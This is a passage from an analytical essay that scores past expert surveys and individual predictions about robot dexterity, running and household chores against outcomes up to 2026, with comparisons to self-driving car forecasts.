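Even an unbroken run of successes can be weak evidence of reliability. If the attempts are independent, a robot that succeeds only 86% of the time still has about a 5% chance of succeeding 20 times in a row. To rule out a success rate below 99% at the same 5% threshold, a company would need about 300 successes in a row. DYNA's robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours, with a reported 99.4% success rate. That run is long enough to be informative about the robot's reliability at folding napkins, but not at other tasks.

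Hudson and colleagues' 100,000 attempts give a precise success rate for one warehouse, and their account is more credible because it reports drops, damage and speeds slower than people's. But no amount of warehouse data can show how a robot would do in a home. According to *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026), Stanford's AI Index reported 89.4% success on a controlled robot benchmark and 12.4% on a realistic household one. The two benchmarks contain different tasks, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the setting alone.

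Shared leaderboards should make results from different companies easier to compare, but testing real robots is expensive, and teams can distort the rankings. In RoboArena, volunteers compare pairs of robot models, and some teams offered to judge but often left assigned comparisons unfinished, according to itcanthink, in *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*

Continued use by a paying customer is stronger evidence of value than an announcement. In October 2025, *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025) presented Blue Jay, a system of several robotic arms, as one of Amazon's newest warehouse technologies. By late February 2026, Amazon had added a note that it no longer used Blue Jay in its operations.

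## Expert surveys on physical tasks, and the outcomes

Rivière and Denain's grades describe robots as they were in 2026, so they can also help score forecasts that experts made years earlier. The most useful set comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), for which Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers in mid-2016 when AI would be able to do each of 32 tasks. Most of the tasks needed only a computer, but three needed a robot: folding laundry, assembling LEGO, and outrunning people over 5 km. The survey therefore allows a comparison between robot and software forecasts made by the same group of experts at the same time.

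### How the survey produced a median date

Grace and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at one of two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 (about 21%) replied. Each respondent saw a random selection of the tasks, so each task received only 24 to 52 answers. Most of the respondents may not have been experts on robots. But Grace and colleagues cite a 2017 survey by Toby Walsh in which roboticists and other AI experts gave similar dates for human-level AI (2065 and 2061 respectively), so a panel of roboticists might not have been much more cautious.

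The question was when a task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. Grace and colleagues turned the answers into a date as follows:

1. Some respondents gave the number of years until they thought the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The others gave the chance at three fixed times, such as 10 and 50 years ahead.
2. For each respondent i, the researchers fitted a smooth curve F_i(t) to the three answers. It gives the probability that the task will be feasible within t years.
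3. They averaged the curves of all n respondents: F(t) = (1/n) Σ F_i(t).
4. The median wait is the value of t at which F(t) = 0.5.

The wording of the question affects the result. In an example from Levermore (2023), *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, respondents asked when AI would have a 50% chance of being able to write a Top 40 song said in 10 years, but those asked for the chance within 10 years said 27.5%. Grace and colleagues averaged the two versions without knowing which was more accurate. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting curves to the responses and combining them also require judgement. An error of a year or two in a median forecast therefore means little.

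### Six forecasts and what happened

The table scores the three robot tasks and three software tasks. It counts time from June 2016 and uses the first convincing public demonstration of each task as the outcome.

| Task | Answers | Median wait | Median date | Outcome by December 2026 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-store employee | 30 | 5.6 years | Early 2022 | Not yet | At least 4.9 years too early |
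| Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions with general-purpose robot hardware | 35 | 8.4 years | Late 2024 | Not yet | At least 2.1 years too early |
| Beat the fastest human runners over 5 km of city streets on two legs | 28 | 11.8 years | Early 2028 | Robot beat the human half-marathon record, April 2026 | About 2 years too late |
| Write simple Python programs from a specification and examples | 36 | 8.2 years | Mid-2024 | OpenAI's Codex, 2021 | About 3 years too late |
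| Write a high-school history essay that would get a high grade | 42 | 9.6 years | Early 2026 | ChatGPT, late 2022 | About 3 years too late |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 45 | 33.8 years | 2050 | DeepSeekMath-V2, late 2025 | About 24 years too late |

The dates for the software tasks are debatable, but both forecasts were too late even if Codex and the first ChatGPT are considered too unreliable and the date is moved to GPT-4's release in March 2023. On the 2024 Putnam contest problems, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model scored 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best student. Solutions were already online, but memorisation is unlikely to fully explain the score. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think had already reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, with 35 points out of 42, according to AI Forecast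 Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026).

Errors in years make long forecasts look worse than short ones, so comparing the actual wait with the predicted one is also useful. The Putnam result took less than a third of the predicted time, while the essay and the programs took about two thirds. Laundry has already taken nearly twice the predicted time, and LEGO a quarter longer. By this measure, the laundry forecast was much further off than the one for running, which took about 84% of the predicted time.

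### Robot races in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, 21 humanoid robots started a half-marathon in Beijing and only six finished (Mukherjee 2026, *Today I learned 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside humans*). All six took more than two and a half hours, and operators had to guide robots throughout the race (China Today 2026, *Showcasing Chinese technological speed*). That performance would have made the 2028 forecast look optimistic.

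A year later, on 19 April 2026, a robot made by the smartphone company Honor finished the same event in 50 minutes and 26 seconds while navigating by itself. The human world record was 57 minutes and 20 seconds. At its average pace, the robot would cover 5 km in just under 12 minutes, while the fastest people need about 12 and a half.

Robots also beat human sprinting records at the World Humanoid Robot Games in August. One won the 100 m final in 8.64 seconds, against Usain Bolt's record of 9.58, according to Global Times' *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s as humanoid robot games close* (2026). The same type of robot ran 400 m in 38.15 seconds, nearly five seconds faster than the human record. Another robot ran 100 m in 9.39 seconds but lost its balance and crashed just after the finish (Global Times, *Tien Kung Ultra robot wins 1st gold medal*, 2026).

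### Why legs may have improved faster than hands

In 2016 the researchers expected laundry first, LEGO second and running last. Running came first, and the other two have yet to happen.

One explanation is that robots can get the data they need for running. Running depends mainly on balance and proprioception, which a physics simulator can reproduce well enough for a robot to practise millions of steps. A foot also meets the road in much the same way at each step, while a hand folding clothes or joining bricks meets a different surface, shape or angle each time. Simulators are also poor at modelling friction and soft materials.

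This explanation fits LEGO better than laundry. Pressing two small bricks together takes accurate alignment and enough force to make them click, and the fingers hide the joint from view. With most clothes, as with the towels in Figure's trial, the exact grip force matters little. Laundry is probably hard mainly because cloth can take so many shapes, which calls for more ordinary practice. So although laundry was the worst miss among the robot forecasts, it is weaker evidence than LEGO that touch data matter.

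Engineering may also explain much of the progress in running. Stronger motors, lighter legs and better cooling help a robot run fast, and running a known course requires far less adaptability than working in an unfamiliar kitchen. Hands are harder to build because many joints have to fit into a small space. Comparing running with folding therefore can't separate the effect of missing data from that of hardware.

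### Did experts err in opposite directions?

For the six tasks in the table, the experts' forecasts were too early for tasks that use the hands and too late for text and mathematics. They were also too late for running, so the errors do not divide neatly between physical and digital tasks.

Levermore scored the forecasts for all 32 tasks up to February 2023. He judged that 10 tasks had been achieved by then, while the forecasts implied about nine. He also calculated a Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 if the task was achieved, 0 if not). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.19. When Levermore shuffled their dates at random among the tasks, the score worsened to 0.31, so the researchers had some idea of which tasks would come first.

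Alexander jokes in *Through a Glass Darkly* that only the experts who were asked to predict the AI revolution did so. Levermore's overall score supports this, but errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. He found that AI had progressed faster than the researchers expected in writing and coding, and more slowly in robotics and game playing.

Missing touch data doesn't easily explain the results for games. The researchers expected AI to outplay the best people at new levels of the video game Angry Birds within three years, sooner than any other task. The game needs no body, and a computer can generate unlimited practice. Laboratories may have lost interest in games once language models became more promising. If so, the effort companies put into a task can matter as much as the data available for it. Lack of interest is a weaker explanation for laundry, since several companies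 have worked hard on it and used it in their demonstrations.

More recent forecasts about software have also been too slow, as the 2016 researchers' forecasts were for text and mathematics. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but were still too slow, and only the leaders of AI companies tended to be slightly too optimistic.

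### How the forecasts moved after 2016

AI researchers' forecasts for when AI could assemble any LEGO set moved in the wrong direction between 2016 and 2019. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports that researchers surveyed in 2019 were more optimistic about the task than those surveyed in 2016.

The original survey team repeated its questions with 738 researchers in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 round, in which each task received about 250 answers. The table ranks the 32 tasks that appeared in both 2016 and 2023 by median date, with 1 for the soonest.

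| Task | Rank in 2016 | Rank in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple Python programs | 11 (tied) | 1 |
| High-school essay | 17 | 2 |
| Folding laundry | 3 | 22 |
| Assembling LEGO | 13 | 27 |
| Putnam contest | 31 | 28 |
| 5 km race | 25 | 29 |

Over seven years, laundry went from one of the tasks researchers expected soonest to one they expected after most of the others. The essay and programming tasks moved to the front, mainly because AI could already do them by then. Two and a half years before the robot half-marathon record, researchers still expected running to come after both laundry and LEGO.

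Between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared, researchers became more optimistic about most tasks. Among those who answered with dates, the expected wait for the running robot shortened by about 3.5 years, much more than the 15 months between the surveys. The wait for laundry shortened by 0.7 years and the wait for LEGO grew by 0.4 years, but both changes were small enough to be due to chance. The researchers seem to have decided that better chatbots were little evidence of when robots would become good with their hands.

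Forecasts about whole occupations followed a similar pattern. In the journal version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that researchers expected AI to replace surgeons, retail salespeople and truck drivers later than they had in 2016, but to replace AI researchers sooner. The first three jobs involve physical work, although regulation and customers' preferences may also have influenced the answers.

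The 2023 survey added a harder physical task, installing the electrical wiring in a new home given a one-sentence request and the information a person would get. The median estimate was that AI could do this in 17 years, around 2040. Researchers expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals. AI models already prove such theorems, while robots still struggle with flexible cables inside a computer case. By 2023, experts had become more cautious in their forecasts for manual tasks, but they still underestimated AI's progress in mathematics.

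The later medians for software tasks are hard to interpret because the surveys repeated every 2016 task, including any that AI had already achieved, and the fitted curves cover only the future. A finished task therefore still receives a median date after the survey. The 2022 and 2023 results can show that researchers expected AI to achieve a task soon, but not that they thought it already had.

### What counts as success

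Whether the laundry forecast came true depends on which clothes count and how fast the robot has to be. The survey's standard was the quality and speed of a shop worker, who folds jeans, jumpers and shirts with buttons as well as T-shirts and shorts. Robots were folding T-shirts and shorts in laboratories by early 2026, and someone satisfied with that could say the forecast came true about four years late. A very literal reader could argue that it had come true before it was made, since commercial laundries have long used machines that fold garments fed in by a person, and the question does not require the robot to start with a heap of clothes. The respondents probably assumed that it did.

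The LEGO task requires a robot that can build any set, so one that could build 95% of sets would still fail. No one has publicly demonstrated a general-purpose robot that can do this, so even a fairly generous judge would say the forecast was too early. The verdict might be different if the task had been to build one simple set.

On a strict reading, the running forecast is still open, because the Honor robot ran 21 km instead of 5 km and did not race the world's fastest people. But the survey's definition of "feasible" largely settles the forecast, because a company whose robot can hold that pace for 21 km could surely stage a 5 km race within a year.

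The same definition affects the other rows. If a laboratory demonstrates something today, it was feasible up to a year ago. Allowing for that year would make the forecasts for software and running look late by up to another year. It would also reduce the minimum error to about four years for laundry and about one year for LEGO. The contrast between hand tasks and text tasks would remain, but the LEGO error would be small enough to come from the wording of the questions or from chance.

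### Physical tests on forecasting platforms

In a well-known question on the forecasting platform Metaculus, users predict when somebody will announce the first general AI system. The system must pass a two-hour conversation test with expert judges, do well on tests of knowledge and programming, and succeed at least once in assembling a detailed model of a Ferrari racing car from written instructions.

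The model car test is much easier than the survey's "any LEGO set", and one success in repeated attempts is enough. A robot that succeeds in only 20% of independent attempts has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten, so the question could resolve years before any robot is reliable enough for a factory. But the test could also delay the question even if AI had passed every test on a screen, because all the conditions must hold at once. A change in the median date may reflect new views about robots, about conversation or about how strictly the moderators will judge. Metaculus has another question about "weakly general" AI with no physical test, but its other conditions are easier too, so the gap between the two dates doesn't measure how much longer forecasters expect physical skills to take.

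Public competitions may provide cleaner tests of forecasts. The 2026 robot games included events that simulated work in logistics, hospitality and households, according to Xinhua's *Humanoid robot beats men's 100m world record in Beijing* (2026). A forecast of the winning score in a fixed household event would be easy to resolve, and the score would reflect failed attempts as well as successes.

Surveys of experts have begun to cover robots more often. The Forecasting Research Institute runs LEAP, a monthly survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and skilled forecasters. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that a recent round covered robotics. That round's long-range forecasts cannot be scored yet, but regular surveys can show how experts change their minds after events such as the half-marathon. Three rounds spread over seven years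 were too far apart to show this.

### How much six forecasts can establish

Two of the six forecasts in the table were too early, and both concern handling objects. If the two early errors had fallen at random among the six tasks, they would have landed on those two about 7% of the time (one chance in 15). However, the grouping was partly chosen after the results were known. If the tasks had been sorted beforehand into three for robots and three for software, both early errors would still be among the robot tasks, but that would happen by chance 20% of the time.

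Even these figures are too favourable, because the forecasts are not independent. Codex, ChatGPT and DeepSeek's mathematics model all came from the same advance in language models, so the three software errors are closer to one large surprise than to three. The laundry and LEGO tasks also depend on many of the same advances in robot hands.

A median forecast can miss by years without being a bad forecast, because the researchers gave the task only an even chance of being done by that date. Laundry and LEGO could have fallen in the slower half of the outcomes they thought possible. That explanation is less plausible for the Putnam error. The survey's best-supported lesson is that AI mastered some difficult work on a screen much sooner than experts expected. The evidence that they overestimated robot hands is weaker.

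## Individual experts' dated predictions about robots, and the outcomes

A survey median combines forecasts from people who may disagree about why a task is hard. Individual forecasters usually explain their dates, so a failed prediction can be evidence against their reasoning as well as the date.

### Moravec's timetable

In *Rise of the Robots* (1999), an article for Scientific American, Moravec expected four generations of robots, roughly ten years apart. By 2010, human-sized robots would have minds comparable to a lizard's and do simple chores such as vacuuming, dusting, delivering packages and taking out the garbage. The second generation would be mouse-like and trainable, and the third would be monkey-like and rehearse tasks in simulation. By 2040, a freely moving robot would match human intellect.

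Moravec based these dates on computing power. He estimated that a computer needs about a billion instructions a second to do the work of the human retina. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina's processing tissue, so he put the whole brain at roughly 10^14 instructions a second.

Chips reached that figure earlier than Moravec expected. He had not expected human-scale computing in robots until about 2040, but by 2022 one high-end graphics chip could perform about 10^15 simple arithmetic operations a second. These operations are cruder than the instructions he had in mind.

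Robots have taken longer to do household chores than Moravec predicted. A company Brooks co-founded has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes, according to his *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, but a robot vacuum does only the first chore on Moravec's list. In February 2026, Epoch AI found that laboratory robots still had significant limits when taking out the trash. If computing power had been the main obstacle, household robots would have arrived earlier than predicted.

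The abilities also arrived in a different order from the one Moravec predicted. AI already proves difficult theorems and robots rehearse walking in simulation, but no robot reliably does all the chores he expected by 2010. His own paradox suggested this order, but his timetable put the chores first because he thought they needed the least computing.

### Sixteen predictions and their outcomes

The table scores 16 predictions. Each has a named author, concerns what robots can physically do, and includes either a date or a checkable claim. This excludes undated ambitions, such as Adcock's founding plan for Figure. Sceptics made most of the predictions, partly because Brooks has published so many dated ones. People also remember striking predictions better than cautious ones, so the table can't show which camp forecasts better overall.

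Brooks published his first list of predictions on 1 January 2018 in *My Dated Predictions* and added more in 2025 in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*. Adcock and Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, made their predictions in posts on X. The roboticist Benjie Holson set a public challenge in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* (2025) and later discussed it in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*. Goldberg's predictions come from an interview in The Robot Report, and Newsday (2025) quotes the roboticist Minas Liarokapis.

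A *resolution criterion* is the stated test for judging whether a forecast came true. Several of these forecasters gave none.

| Forecaster and date | Prediction | Resolution criterion | Outcome by December 2026 | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1999 | Person-sized robots do simple chores by 2010 | The chores he listed | Missed | Growth in computing power |
| Moravec, 1999 | A freely moving robot matches human intellect by 2040 | None | Open | The same |
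| Brooks, January 2018 | Dexterous robot hands generally available no earlier than 2030, but by 2040 | None for "dexterous" | Open | Widely used robot hands had not improved in 40 years |
| Brooks, January 2018 | Laboratory demonstration of a robot that can get around almost any US home, no earlier than 2026 | Must cope with steps, clutter and narrow gaps | Right | What is easy for people is still very hard for robots |
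| Brooks, January 2018 | A robot that gives elderly people physical help, no earlier than 2028 | Several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed | Almost certainly right | Adoption takes longer than people expect |
| Brooks, January 2018 | Laboratory demonstration of delivery from a vehicle to inside a house, no earlier than 2025 | Package inside the front door | Right | The same |
| Brooks, March 2025 | Robots' usable dexterity still "pathetic" beyond 2036 | None | Open | Developers collect the wrong data and teach the wrong thing |
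| Musk, July 2024 | Tesla has "genuinely useful" humanoids for its own use in 2025 | None for "useful" | Missed | None in the post |
| Musk, April 2025 | Robots surpass the best surgeons within about five years | None | Open | A robot already inserts brain electrodes better than people can |
| Adcock, February 2025 | Figure begins testing robots in homes in 2025 | None for "alpha testing" | Hard to verify | Fast progress with its Helix model |
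| Holson, September 2025 | The hardest household tasks in his challenge take 12 to 18 months | Uncut video of an autonomous robot | Too pessimistic for most | Robots lacked touch, force feedback and finger control |
| Holson, September 2025 | Hanging up a dress shirt takes 3 to 10 years | The same | Open | Buttons are hard, and strong robot hands don't fit in sleeves |
| Holson, 2026 | Home robots are at least 6 years away | None | Open | Reliability takes years |
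| Goldberg, September 2025 | No robot can pick up a wine glass or change a light bulb | A demonstration | Wrong about the glass, partly overtaken on the bulb | Robots can't place their fingertips precisely enough |
| Goldberg, September 2025 | No humanoid surgeons or butlers within 10 years | None | Open until 2035 | Poor dexterity and too little data |
| Liarokapis, September 2025 | Dexterous home robots take more than 10 years | None | Open | Scarce training data, according to the article |

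### Brooks's scorecards

Most of Brooks's predictions give a "no earlier than" date. Such a prediction fails only if the event comes early, so a forecaster could build an excellent record by choosing very late dates. Brooks's dates are still somewhat informative, because many people in 2018 were promising the same things sooner. A "by" date is riskier, and he gave only one for a robot's physical skills, predicting dexterous hands by 2040 and writing "I hope!" beside it.

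Brooks reviews the list every January. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, he reports that no laboratory has shown a home robot that can cross a cluttered house with even one step in it. He grants that Amazon's Astro and Matic's robot vacuum navigate houses well, but neither can handle steps. He doesn't count small four-legged robots, which he considers unsafe around children and unable to do anything useful in a home. Figure's September 2026 trial in 30 unfamiliar homes is consistent with his prediction of "no earlier than 2026", even if it qualifies as a demonstration.

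Brooks's delivery prediction is more debatable. In 2019, a carmaker and a humanoid-robot company released a film of a robot getting out of a van and taking a package to a front step. Brooks calls it theatre, and the pavement was wide and almost empty, and the robot did not put the package inside the door. But if the film counts as a laboratory demonstration, it came six years before his earliest date.

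In July 2026, Brooks declared that his 2028 predictions about elder care and deployed delivery robots were correct, 18 months early. He wrote that no robot had repeatedly performed even one of the elder-care tasks, so a product that does several is very unlikely to appear by the end of 2027. He blames part of the delay on a lack of funding for basic research, which he had expected the world to provide.

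Brooks also gives a physical reason, which is that a robot supporting a frail person has to sense and control forces. He thinks no current robot comes close to doing this safely and comfortably. This is a stronger argument that robots are missing a kind of data than his general one about dexterity, because a person's weight can shift before a camera shows much movement, and a robot can't learn by trial and error when its mistakes would make the person fall.

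Most of the errors Brooks admits to came from optimism. He expected faster progress on electric cars, people on Mars and conversational agents with long-term memory. But he underestimated SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, which went from 46 launches to 582 in eight years. He had also predicted that the next big thing in AI after deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, from work that researchers had already published. Large language models fit this description, but he did not foresee them. As late as January 2023, he thought the next big thing might be neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules. He got the date right without knowing what was coming, so a correct date is weak evidence that a forecaster's reasons were right.

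One of Brooks's five newer predictions, which run to 1 January 2036, is about humanoid robots. He predicts that their usable dexterity will remain "pathetic compared to human hands", and that walking robots will stay too unsafe to be near people unless somebody invents new mechanical systems. He adds that dexterity may improve markedly and still be pathetic. By 2036, a robot with two-fingered grippers might do most of a household's chores slowly, and Brooks and his critics could both say they had been right. A predicted success rate on a fixed list of tasks would prevent this ambiguity.

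Brooks also has a commercial interest in the question, as do the people he criticises. His company makes wheeled warehouse robots, and he says investors have asked why it bothers making them when humanoids will soon take over most jobs.

### Dates from company leaders

Musk posted in July 2024 that Tesla would have useful humanoid robots in low production for its own use in 2025. He said they would "hopefully" be in high production for other companies in 2026, which is too tentative to score. In October 2024, Tesla showed Optimus robots that appeared to act by themselves, but people were controlling them remotely, according to eWeek's *1st World Humanoid Robot Games*. The 2025 prediction failed by Musk's own account. In January 2026, he told investors that Optimus was still in research and development and was not doing a material amount of work in Tesla's factories.

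Elon Musk's prediction about surgeons is based on a machine from Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that inserts electrodes with a speed and precision people can't match. The machine does one narrow job, so its success is little evidence that a robot could take over a whole operation, in which the surgeon has to respond to bleeding or unusual anatomy.

Adcock said in February 2025 that Figure would start "alpha testing" its robots in homes that year, two years earlier than planned. An alpha test is a company's own early trial, so one robot in an employee's kitchen might satisfy the prediction, and outsiders would have little way to check. Figure did not release detailed results from unfamiliar homes until September 2026.

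Brooks also cites an unnamed chief executive of a humanoid company who expected the robots to be in 10% of American households by 2030. That would be about 13 million homes. Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. If production multiplied by a factor g every year, total output from 2026 to 2030 would be

16,000 × (g + g² + g³ + g⁴ + g⁵).

Even if every robot goes to an American home, this reaches 13 million only if g is about 3.6. Brooks considers Falcon 9's growth phenomenal, and its launch total grew by 38% a year. The household forecast would be implausible even if robots already had perfect hands.

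Other company leaders are more cautious. Brooks quotes a December 2025 Wall Street Journal article in which Kaan Dogrusoz, chief executive of Weave Robotics, compared today's humanoids to the Newton, Apple's failed hand-held computer. When Weave's laundry-folding robot stalls, a remote operator takes over, according to Quartz's *China's robot Olympics just ended*.

### Holson's fifteen household tasks

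Holson, who works with Brooks, designed his challenge partly as a forecast. In September 2025, most of the impressive robots learned a short activity from hundreds of demonstrations, without touch or force feedback. He looked for tasks that would require more. He thought using a key needs precise alignment and force. Peeling an orange needs fingertips that are both strong and accurate, and opening a dog-waste bag means sliding its two layers apart between the fingers.

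The rules required an uncut, real-time video of a general-purpose robot working autonomously. The robot could take up to ten times as long as Holson had taken himself. He expected robots to do some bronze tasks within a month or two and most silver and gold ones over the next six months. He thought the hardest would take a year to a year and a half. IHMC Robotics won the first medal in October, when its robot went through a door in 18 seconds.

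In *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics*, published on 22 December 2025, Physical Intelligence showed its robots doing most of the tasks on the list. The table gives each task's status in early 2026, when Holson reviewed the results in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*. "Done" without a name means Physical Intelligence did it.

| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Push door with a round knob: done by IHMC | Self-closing push door: not done | Self-closing pull door: done |
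| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt: done | Turn a sock inside out: done | Hang and button a dress shirt: not done |
| Tools | Clean a window with spray and paper towels: done | Make a peanut butter sandwich: done | Use a key: done, but with two grippers |
| Fingertips | Roll matched socks: done by Sunday Robotics | Use a dog-waste bag: done | Peel an orange: done only with a tool |
| Wet work | Wipe a counter with a sponge: done | Clean peanut butter off the gripper: done | Wash a greasy pan: done |

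Scientific American credits Physical Intelligence with 11 of the 15 tasks, a total that seems to include the orange. The company doesn't count the orange, because using a tool broke the rules.

Physical Intelligence made these robots by fine-tuning its existing model, π0.6. Most tasks took less than nine hours of new data. The robots succeeded 52% of the time on average and completed 72% of the steps, counting unfinished attempts. For comparison, the company trained a vision-language model, which had no previous robot training, on the same tasks. It never succeeded and completed 9% of the steps.

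Neither version had force sensors, so touch can't explain the difference between them. Previous robot training alone raised the average from zero to 52%. On these tasks, the main limit was too little robot experience, which Holson had mistaken for a lack of touch.

The robots may still have used information about force. Holson explains that the wrist cameras sit close to the fingers and can record the rubber fingertips bending. When a robot spreads peanut butter, they show the knife pressing into the bread. Brooks doubted that inferring force from images would be enough, although a camera a few centimetres from the contact records much more than an ordinary web video.

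The tasks that remained undone are not clear evidence that touch was the limit either. Physical Intelligence said its gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve and physically unable to peel an orange. The push door probably went unclaimed for lack of entrants, since a robot had already managed the harder pull door. Of these tasks, using the key is the most likely to need touch. In Holson's version, somebody drops a keyring into the robot's hand, and the same hand has to find the right key, turn it round and insert it, but Physical Intelligence's robot picked the key up from a table and used both grippers to position it.

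In April 2026, a robot from the Chinese company RobotEra peeled an orange without tools, according to gmt8press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026). Machine Heart's *How a Chinese Company Swept the Embodied Intelligence Olympics* reports that this took 1 minute 47 seconds, while Physical Intelligence took 2 minutes 46 seconds with a tool. If these reports are right, a robot did one of Holson's most force-dependent tasks about seven months after he set it.

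One successful video was enough to win, so the results are weak evidence of how well robots would handle daily use. Holson warns that the robot might fail with a different table, lighting or sock, and that each step towards wider use seems to need about ten times as much data. Jonathan Roberts, a robotics professor at Queensland University of Technology, thinks the hardest part of household work is recognising that something has gone wrong and deciding what to do next, and a video of a successful attempt may never test this.

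Holson's second list is harder, and several of its tasks depend on speed. It includes catching a thrown egg, hammering in a nail, throwing a yo-yo, sorting a hand of cards and putting a cover on a duvet. Humanoids at the World Humanoid Robot Games still struggled with hammering in August 2026, according to Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids’ rapid progress — and flaws* (2026). One robot hand won events in nail fixing, cable connection and bottle opening, but a person was controlling it through gloves made by MANUS, which describes the runs in *Gold Medals at the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games* (2026). The wins therefore show that the hand can do these tasks, but not that an AI model can control it well enough to do them.

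### Goldberg's light bulb and ten-year estimate

In the interview published in September 2025, Goldberg gave picking up a wine glass and changing a light bulb as examples of things that "no robot can do". The first example looked wrong by that November, when Sunday Robotics showed its robot moving wine glasses from a table to a dishwasher.

Goldberg's prediction about the light bulb is harder to judge. In 2026, Niu and colleagues' robot scored 35% at screwing in a bulb, with partial credit for unfinished attempts. Changing a bulb at home also means reaching the fitting and removing the old bulb, without breaking either bulb, and nobody appears to have shown a robot doing all of this reliably. Goldberg was right that the job is hard for robots, but too absolute about what they could do.

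Neither example clearly tests whether robots need touch. Goldberg said the wine glass was difficult because the robot had to locate it in space, move its fingertips to exactly the right place and close them properly. Better vision and control would solve the first two problems.

Goldberg's longer forecast is that humanoids will not become surgeons or butlers in the next two, five "or even 10 years", which nobody can check before September 2035. His main reason is the shortage of robot data, which is already less severe because companies have begun collecting human video much faster than he assumed. A forecaster who accepted the ten-year figure because of that shortage should now expect a somewhat shorter wait, unless the new video proves a poor substitute for robot data.

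After seeing the results of his challenge, Holson cut his estimate for home robots from at least 15 years away to at least six. Few forecasters explain so clearly what changed their minds. But nine years is a large revision for evidence that came mostly from one company's robots, which failed about half the time.

### Self-driving cars as a comparison

Driving is a useful control case because it needs little touch. Cameras, radar and lasers record most of what matters outside the car, and ordinary sensors measure its speed, acceleration and wheel slip. Every trip adds to an already plentiful supply of data. Brooks points out that a car also has only three main controls (steering, engine torque and braking), while a humanoid has around 80 joints. If missing touch data were the main reason that predicted dates for robots turn out wrong, predicted dates for self-driving cars should have been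 much more accurate.

Brooks keeps a list of 20 predictions about self-driving cars that major executives made around 2017. Eighteen had fallen due by the end of 2025, and by his count none had come true. In April 2019, Musk predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road in 2020. In October 2025, he announced that Austin would have 500 by the end of the year, but in November he cut the target to doubling the fleet, to about 60 cars. Tesla also missed its target of expanding to six more cities in 2025.

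Driverless technology did improve. In a 2004 desert race held by DARPA, the American defence research agency, the best of 15 driverless vehicles covered only about seven miles of the 142-mile course, according to Quartz. Google's project, now Waymo, had cars on public roads by 2009. By August 2025, it had roughly 1,800 cars carrying passengers in five American cities and planned to add five more cities in 2026.

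Brooks predicted in 2018 that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. By 2024, eight years before that date, Waymo had a service in San Francisco that he says "looks and feels like this". He doesn't count it, because the cars can get help from remote staff. This strict definition keeps his own prediction from counting as wrong, and it also helps to make the executives' predictions wrong. By a passenger's standard, Brooks was too pessimistic about taxis, but the executives' predictions were still years too early.

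Brooks also predicted that such services would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. In July 2026, he relaxed the definition for this prediction to include cars with remote help. The prediction still looks safe, because Waymo would have to go from about ten cities to 50 in a single year.

Waymo's recent problems show that a robot can fail for reasons other than a missing sense. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, its cars encountered more than 7,000 dark traffic signals. The cars could treat these as four-way stops, but sometimes asked a person to confirm. So many requests arrived at once that replies were delayed, and stationary cars blocked junctions. On another occasion, a Waymo repeatedly tried to squeeze past a delivery truck outside Brooks's house while the truck's driver was loading a long pallet, and Brooks had to stand in the car's way.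 The car needed to understand what the driver was doing, which a human motorist could have seen at a glance.

A missed date is only weak evidence that a lack of touch data is the main obstacle to dexterous robots. Suppose that this lack would make any company leader's date for such a robot certain to fail. The record on self-driving cars suggests that leaders' dates fail at least 90% of the time even when no important sense is missing. A missed date is then at most 1/0.9, or about 1.11, times as likely if touch is the obstacle as if it isn't. Someone who was 50% confident that touch was the main obstacle should therefore become at most about 53% confident. Repeated misses by the same optimistic person add even less.

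The comparison is imperfect because a taxi has to be extremely reliable before it is useful, since a driving mistake can kill, whereas a robot that drops a towel can pick it up again. Household robots might therefore go from demonstration to product faster than cars did, at least for chores with soft or sturdy objects. Holson measures Waymo's delay as 15 years, from its first drives on public roads to the year he could buy a ride. The same delay after Physical Intelligence's demonstrations would put useful home robots in about 2040, while his own revised estimate allows for them as early as 2032.

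## How to weigh a missing kind of data in a forecast

Forecasters who agree that robots lack touch data still give dates decades apart, because they disagree about whether closing the gap will take basic research, money or better learning algorithms. The gap may hardly matter for forecasts about work done entirely on a computer, such as AI research.

### A long wait or a large bill

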